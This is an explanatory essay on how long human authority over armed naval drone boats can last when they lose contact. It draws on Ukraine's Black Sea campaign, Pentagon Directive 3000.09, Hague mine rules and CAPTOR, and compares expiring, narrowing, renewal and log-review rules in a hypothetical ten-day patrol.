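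Even some of the newest weapons on the boats have human pilots. Janes reported that in April 2026 a Ukrainian operator flew a small interceptor drone from a boat into a Shahed attack drone, which the interceptor's maker called a first. The boats may have abilities that Ukraine keeps secret. Officials also have reasons to exaggerate, because Ukraine raises public donations for the Sea Baby and wants to build naval drones with its allies.

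Ukraine seems to have gone further in letting software attack on land, where attack drones fly for minutes. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), Мартищенко describes how troops use AI at the front. One person quoted there says the software can spot a target a kilometre away that a pilot may not even see. If endurance were the main reason to let software attack, the boats should have been ahead of these drones.

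### Boats that came ashore or drifted

In September 2022, a few days after the failed first approach to Sevastopol, an uncrewed boat washed ashore near the city. It was probably one of the boats that had lost their satellite link. Since then, fishermen have found a Magura off Trabzon in Turkey, and the Romanian navy has blown up a drifting Sea Baby off Constanța. A newer Sargan-family boat with electronic warfare equipment washed up in Romania, and people in Benghazi photographed another that appeared to be disabled after the November attack (Sutton (2026), in *Ukrainian USV Linked To Attack On Russian warship Identified*).

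A stranded boat shows that its operators could neither bring it home nor destroy it, but not why. Jamming could have cut the link, or a flooded engine or a machine-gun bullet could have disabled the boat. After the Kotov sank, Russian aircraft found and destroyed the three damaged Maguras.

Group 13 has acknowledged that its boats had communication problems in May 2023, when they damaged the intelligence ship Ivan Khurs near the Bosphorus. Thirteen admitted to the BBC that Russia can jam the signal, but said that the boats have back-up connections and can overcome the jamming, though he wouldn't explain how.

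Ukraine's published videos make human control look more dependable than it probably is, and these strays help correct that impression. A boat that loses its link sends back no video, and the services have little reason to hold a press briefing about a failed mission. Ukraine also hasn't published how many boats it has launched or how many lost contact.

Lukashevych said that the new Sea Babies carry several self-destruct systems to prevent capture. The SBU hasn't disclosed what triggers them. Self-destructing automatically when contact fails would be a form of lost-link behaviour, and would endanger any fishing boat alongside. But a boat drifting with 250 kilograms of explosive also endangers anyone who finds it. None of the accounts of these stray boats describes one choosing and attacking a ship while out of contact, which would be a much worse failure.

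### Does time at sea lead to wider discretion?

The Kotov hunt is good evidence that long-endurance drones don't necessarily need discretion. The boats operated for up to two days against a manoeuvring ship with civilian vessels around it, and people still made the attack decisions. People also decided which kinds of ship were worth attacking. Group 13's commander said in Militarnyi's *Russia has no significant capabilities to use naval drones* that the group at first considered only Russian Navy ships, but added small patrol boats as targets became scarce.

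Evidence also suggests that longer missions create demand for automation. When Russian ships stay in harbour, operators wait longer and get more tired, which leads to mistakes. Thirteen told Associated Press that these ships often go no more than 25 miles out, fire their missiles and return. A drone boat waiting for one may send back many hours of video of empty water. Thirteen wants AI partly to reduce that workload.

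The boats are also gaining range. The SBU says it has extended the Sea Baby's range from 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres, which at 22 knots means about 37 hours of sailing instead of 25. The Magura V7 can carry a generator that lets it stay out longer (StrategyPage's *Weapons* (2026)). But twelve more hours at sea adds only one and a half operator shifts, and software that alerts an operator when a ship appears would deal with most of the boredom without needing permission to attack.

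Jamming is a stronger reason to let the boats finish an attack by themselves. It is likely to be worst close to a defended ship or port, where losing the video for even a few seconds can make an operator miss. A boat faces this problem whether its trip lasted two hours or two days. A navy could solve much of it by having a person choose the target ship before the link fails and leaving software only to steer the last stretch.

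Endurance therefore helps explain why Ukraine wants software to help keep watch, but jamming and fast fights better explain why it might let software fire. A boat that waits for days near an enemy port also gives the enemy more time to jam it. If it is jammed and may attack only a ship that an operator has already chosen, the wait could be wasted. Ukraine's services would then be tempted to let the boat choose its own target, and Thirteen's forecast suggests that at least one of them expects to do so.

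### What would differ in an ocean war

Distances in the Black Sea are short. At 22 knots, a boat from Odesa would reach Sevastopol, roughly 160 nautical miles away, in about seven hours, and Sochi, about 450 nautical miles away by the route around Crimea, in about 20 hours. A 5,000-mile Pacific crossing at the same speed would take nine and a half days, and none of Ukraine's boats could carry enough fuel for it.

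Longer voyages also make it harder to choose a target before departure. A ship moving at 15 knots can travel about 110 nautical miles in the time a drone takes to get from Odesa to Sevastopol, but more than 3,400 during the Pacific crossing. Ukraine's operators usually know roughly where to find their targets because the Russian fleet has only a few ports, and several of the ships they hit were at a pier. In the open ocean, a drone group would need either regular updates from its supervisor or permission to search for and identify ships on its own.

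Commercial satellites have made it much easier for Ukraine to provide that news, despite the outages. China might do more than Russia has to jam or attack them, and a US group hiding from Chinese sensors might have to keep its transmitters off. But distance alone doesn't break a satellite link, and supervisors in California can already direct a ship off Japan.

The Benghazi attack suggests another way to cover long distances. If the SBU did use a mothership, the larger vessel made the long voyage and the attack boats needed to operate for only a few hours. The US Navy could do something similar in the Pacific and keep people in control of each attack. But it would have to bring the mothership within a few hundred miles of the enemy, and a navy with long-range missiles and patrol aircraft would be much more likely to find it than the Russians were off Libya.

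## Whether an order given at departure can stay valid for weeks

A navy that expects its drones to lose contact can have people make the weapons decisions before the group sails. A commander marks out an area, lists the ships the group may attack, and signs a standing order. If the order still fits the situation when the group acts on it, a person has in a real sense made the decision, even though nobody is watching. People disagree about how long such an order continues to fit.

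### How quickly information goes out of date

Suppose a patrol aircraft saw an enemy ship an hour ago, and the ship can move at up to 20 knots. It could now be anywhere within 20 nautical miles of where it was seen, an area of about 1,260 square nautical miles. After 24 hours the radius is 480 nautical miles and the area is about 724,000 square nautical miles, 576 times as large, because the area grows with the square of the time.

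A group can't search fast enough to make up for this. A boat moving at 12 knots that detects ships up to ten nautical miles away on either side covers 240 square nautical miles an hour. The circle grows by about 3,770 square nautical miles in the second hour, so even 15 boats would fall behind.

The circle also takes in more merchant ships as it grows. With one for every 1,000 square nautical miles, it holds one or two after an hour and more than 700 after a day. A classifier that mistook 2% of those 700 for the enemy ship would produce about 14 false matches. After an hour, boats ordered to attack "the warship last seen here" can therefore rely mostly on the aircraft's sighting, but after a day they must rely almost entirely on their own ability to recognise the ship.

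These figures are a worst case. Ships keep to lanes, head for ports and must go around land, so a good guess about the destination can shrink the circle a great deal. If a boat keeps the ship in sight throughout, the ship's reported position stays current.

Other things can change without affecting a ship's position. Its captain may have surrendered or taken civilian survivors aboard, or its owner may have sold it and put it under a neutral flag. A camera might pick up a white flag or a crowd on deck, but no camera or radar can detect that two governments have agreed to a ceasefire. If the fighting had a 1% chance of stopping each day, the chance would be about 7% over a week and 26% over 30 days.

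Governments once allowed for this delay in their peace treaties. The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, required each side to return any ship it captured off most of the North American coast more than 12 days after ratification. In the most distant seas, the limit was 120 days. More than four months after ratification, the American warship Peacock met the Nautilus, a brig of the East India Company, near Java. The brig's commander said that the war was over, but the Peacock's captain, Lewis Warrington, suspected a trick and opened fire, killing several people. He gave the brig back once he had seen proof. A drone group in his position would need software that could receive such a message and judge whether to believe it.

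An order to search a strait and report any destroyers can remain sensible for weeks, because the strait's location and a destroyer's appearance hardly change in that time. An order to attack the destroyers also depends on the war still being on.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rules on this are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete their engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A group that is out of contact can't get that input, so it would have to end the engagement.

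The directive sets no maximum duration. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, notes that it limited only time and that the current version added a limit on area. He concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". But a 30-day patrol inside a marked area is bounded in both, so this rule does not prohibit a patrol of that length if the commander intended it.

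The directive doesn't define "engagement", so it is also unclear when the time limit starts. If an engagement begins when a vessel picks out a target, the limit might cover only a ten-minute attack, without limiting how long the vessel may wait before attacking. If it begins when a commander activates the weapon, which is how the Red Cross interprets "attack" in the laws of war, the limit covers the whole patrol. Scharre's reading, in which the weapon itself has to be bounded, is closer to the second interpretation.

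Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a class of warship doesn't. The directive doesn't limit how old the selection may be, so a drone could attack a flotilla two weeks after a commander selected it at departure and still count as semi-autonomous. But the drone would have to establish that the ships it had found were that flotilla, which gets harder as the area the flotilla could have reached grows.

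The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft would not, after losing communications, choose and attack targets that an authorised person hadn't already selected. The 2023 version leaves this requirement out. The omission has a limited effect because a boat that started choosing its own targets when the link failed would have an autonomous mode, and most weapons with such a mode need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. However, officials can approve such a weapon, whereas the old rule required designers of semi-autonomous weapons to prevent this behaviour.

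The Navy doesn't need the senior officials' approval for a weapon that defends an uncrewed vessel against objects such as missiles, provided that operators supervise it and can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. According to Scharre, this exception would let the Pentagon put a system like Aegis, which defends American warships against aircraft and missiles, on a ship with nobody aboard. During a week without contact, no operator could step in. A lawyer might argue that the exception still applies, because the directive's test is how the weapon is "designed", not whether the link is working. That argument is harder to defend for a vessel that the Navy intends to send out of contact for days.

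The senior officials would also have to review an approved weapon again if its mission or surroundings changed substantially. Moving a boat from six-hour harbour defence to month-long ocean patrols would probably qualify. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

The directive may soon change. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June ordering the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing about what the update should contain in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, which leaves the January 2023 text as the latest public version. The memorandum also requires a yearly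 review. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The rules could therefore change several times during one ship's working life.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to defence secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could weaken existing safeguards, including limits on area and the ability to terminate an attack. Other senators want to put safeguards into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defence bill that the Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. Under the draft, autonomous weapons would have to allow supervision, include a way for people to intervene, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. None of these provisions sets a time limit in hours, and the draft still had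 to pass both houses of Congress.

The Navy might not use the freedom that the lack of a time limit gives it. A former official whose office rewrote the directive complained in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had believed the 2012 version banned autonomous weapons altogether.

### Mines that wait for months

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many unattended naval mines broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes. At the 1907 Hague peace conference, China's delegate estimated that the mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians.

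Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored contact mines can stay dangerous for much longer, but they must become harmless as soon as they break loose. The navy that laid them must do its utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. If it stops watching the minefield, it must warn shipping about the danger area as soon as military needs allow.

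The treaty doesn't require anyone to watch an anchored mine continuously. Its strictest time limit applies to drifting mines, because nobody can predict where they will be or tell ships how to avoid them.

Navies later added timers to mines. When the United States mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong in May 1972, it set the mines to activate after 72 hours so that foreign ships could leave first. American ships and helicopters swept the waters after the 1973 ceasefire and set off only one mine, largely because timers had already destroyed or disarmed the others. The timers worked like an order with a start time and an expiry date.

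A contact mine explodes when something hits it. CAPTOR, which the US Navy introduced in 1979, was much closer to an autonomous weapon. It was a torpedo in a container moored in deep water, where it could wait for months. It listened for submarines, ignored the sound of surface ships, and released the torpedo when it detected a suitable target. The decision to attack therefore came from software, or at least from electronic circuits, long after the crew had laid the mine.

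CAPTOR is the best precedent for the view that a standing order can last for months. The US Navy accepted a weapon that it could not contact and that chose its own target by comparing sounds. But CAPTOR had unusual advantages. Almost every submarine is a warship, so there were few civilian vessels it could mistake for a target, and the Navy could protect its own submarines by keeping them out of the area. Each container also held only one torpedo. CAPTOR has no public combat record, so it is better evidence of what a navy was willing to deploy than of how well such a weapon would choose targets.

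The main difference between a mobile group and a minefield is the area each can threaten. A moored torpedo with a range of six nautical miles endangers about 110 square nautical miles of sea. A boat that can travel at 15 knots for a day could reach any point within about 407,000 square nautical miles. A merchant captain who has been warned of a minefield can sail around it, but a patrolling group may come to the ship. Warning shipping about a moving group would also require either closing an enormous area or revealing the group's position to the enemy.

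The navy could make the group more like a minefield by confining it to a small area and announcing the area. The precedents from mines best support weeks of unattended operation under those conditions. They give much less support to a group that roams the ocean looking for targets, which is more like a self-propelled drifting mine.

A drone boat can take precautions that a mine can't. It can move away, take another photograph, listen for a broadcast or wait for a second boat to check the target. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions, so a navy would find it harder to excuse a drone boat's attack on a hospital ship than a mine's.

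The 1907 treaty covers only contact mines and torpedoes, not armed boats, and it requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines without defining them, so its limits on time and area might not apply to a torpedo waiting in a moored container, though they would apply to the same torpedo on a boat.

### A ten-day patrol that loses contact

Four armed drone vessels leave for a ten-day patrol during a war. Their standing order lets them attack the ships of one enemy flotilla inside a marked area. They lose all contact with their supervisor at the end of day three and don't regain it until they return. The flotilla enters the area on day five. A ceasefire begins at noon on day six, and on day eight one of the flotilla's warships crosses the area on its way home.

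The commander would have wanted the group to attack on day five and hold fire on day eight. The table shows what the group would do under several rules, assuming its software works and identifies every ship correctly.

| Rule | Flotilla on day five | Warship on day eight |
|---|---|---|
| Order valid for the whole patrol | Attacks | Attacks, two days into the ceasefire |
| Permission expires after 24 hours of silence | Follows | Follows |
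| Permission expires after 72 hours of silence | Attacks | Follows |
| Authority narrows in stages | Follows | Watches |
| Supervisor must renew permission every six hours | Follows | Follows |
| Logs reviewed on return, no other limit | Attacks | Attacks; reviewers find out on day ten |

**Expiring orders.** The 72-hour limit gives the right result on both days, but only because of when the ships happened to arrive. Permission to attack lasts until the end of day six, 12 hours after the ceasefire begins, so a warship that crossed the area that evening could have been attacked. If the flotilla had arrived on day seven with the war still on, the group would have let it pass. The commander has to choose the limit without knowing when ships will arrive or when a ceasefire will begin. A 24-hour limit is safer in this example, but the group would then let the whole flotilla pass.

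When a time limit starts matters as much as how long it lasts. If the 72 hours had run from departure rather than the last contact, permission would have expired just as the link failed. Counting from departure is easier to check and to explain to a court, but it can disarm a group that was in contact with its supervisor a minute earlier.

**Narrowing authority.** A commander could also remove permissions one at a time. For the first 24 hours of silence, the group could attack any ship in the flotilla. For the next 48 hours, it could attack only a ship it had kept in sight since the supervisor selected it. After that it would only watch, and after five days it would leave for a meeting point. These limits account for information going out of date, because a ship under continuous observation can't be confused with the hundreds of others in the circle. However, if a ceasefire began on the second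 or third day of silence, the group could still attack a ship it had been following.

In the example, the flotilla arrives during the second stage, and no drone has been watching it, so the group can follow it but not attack. The commander gets a record of where the flotilla went instead of an attack, and could get that record sooner by having one drone leave to find a working link. The group also abandons its area at the end of day eight. An enemy that learned the schedule could time its jamming to exploit it.

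Permission to shoot down incoming missiles could reasonably last longer than permission to attack ships, because the decision to fire depends on what the vessel's radar detects at that moment and very little on information from before communications stopped. The group could still hit friendly aircraft, and that risk may grow if the group no longer has their current positions.

Each stage also makes testing harder. After a system's first round of operational tests, the Pentagon's weapons testers can require more tests for every new operating state and for changes to how the system moves between states. With four stages, they would have to check that all four vessels changed stages at the right time, including one that had missed a message from the others.

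Under a renewal rule, the group's permission lapses unless the supervisor renews it at each contact. If jamming blocks a renewal, the group loses authority the commander wants it to have. Under a recall rule, permission continues unless the supervisor cancels it, so jamming that blocks a recall leaves the group with authority the commander wants to take away.

The supervisor can broadcast renewals even when the group is keeping radio silence. A ten-day patrol with a renewal every six hours needs about 40. If each has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, two will fail on average, and the group will be unable to attack for a total of about 12 hours. If the commander made each renewal last 12 hours, the group could miss one and still be allowed to attack. That would cut the average lost time to little more than half an hour, but the group could then keep attacking for up to 12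 hours after a ceasefire began.

In the example, permission lapses within six hours of the last contact, so the group misses the flotilla on day five. This limit would be the greatest handicap against an enemy that could jam communications for days. A supervisor who has already renewed the same order 39 times, without any pictures from the silent group, may also approve the fortieth renewal out of habit.

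**Reviewing logs on return** restricts the group least during the patrol, because the group can attack whenever its order allows. It is also the only one of the four remedies that does nothing to prevent the attack on day eight. Seven silent days on four vessels produce 672 hours of recordings, which would take one person 84 eight-hour shifts to watch. Reviewers would need software to pick out the important parts, and might keep the vessels in port while they worked. If a vessel sinks or destroys itself in an attack, its log may be lost.

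Reviewing a patrol helps later ones. Reviewers might find that the area was full of fishing boats by day four, or that the group twice came close to attacking the wrong ship. The next commander could then shorten the period the order covers or move the boundary. The Senate committee's draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that one squadron could learn from another's patrol.

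A commander could combine several of these rules, for instance by renewing permission by broadcast while the broadcasts get through and applying a 24-hour limit when they don't. How long that limit should be depends on whether it would be worse to hold fire by mistake or to attack by mistake. If the flotilla were carrying an invasion force, letting it pass on day five might lose the war, so a government might accept a 72-hour limit in a strait it had already declared closed. If the ceasefire were fragile, sinking one warship on day eight could restart the fighting, and even six hours might be too long.
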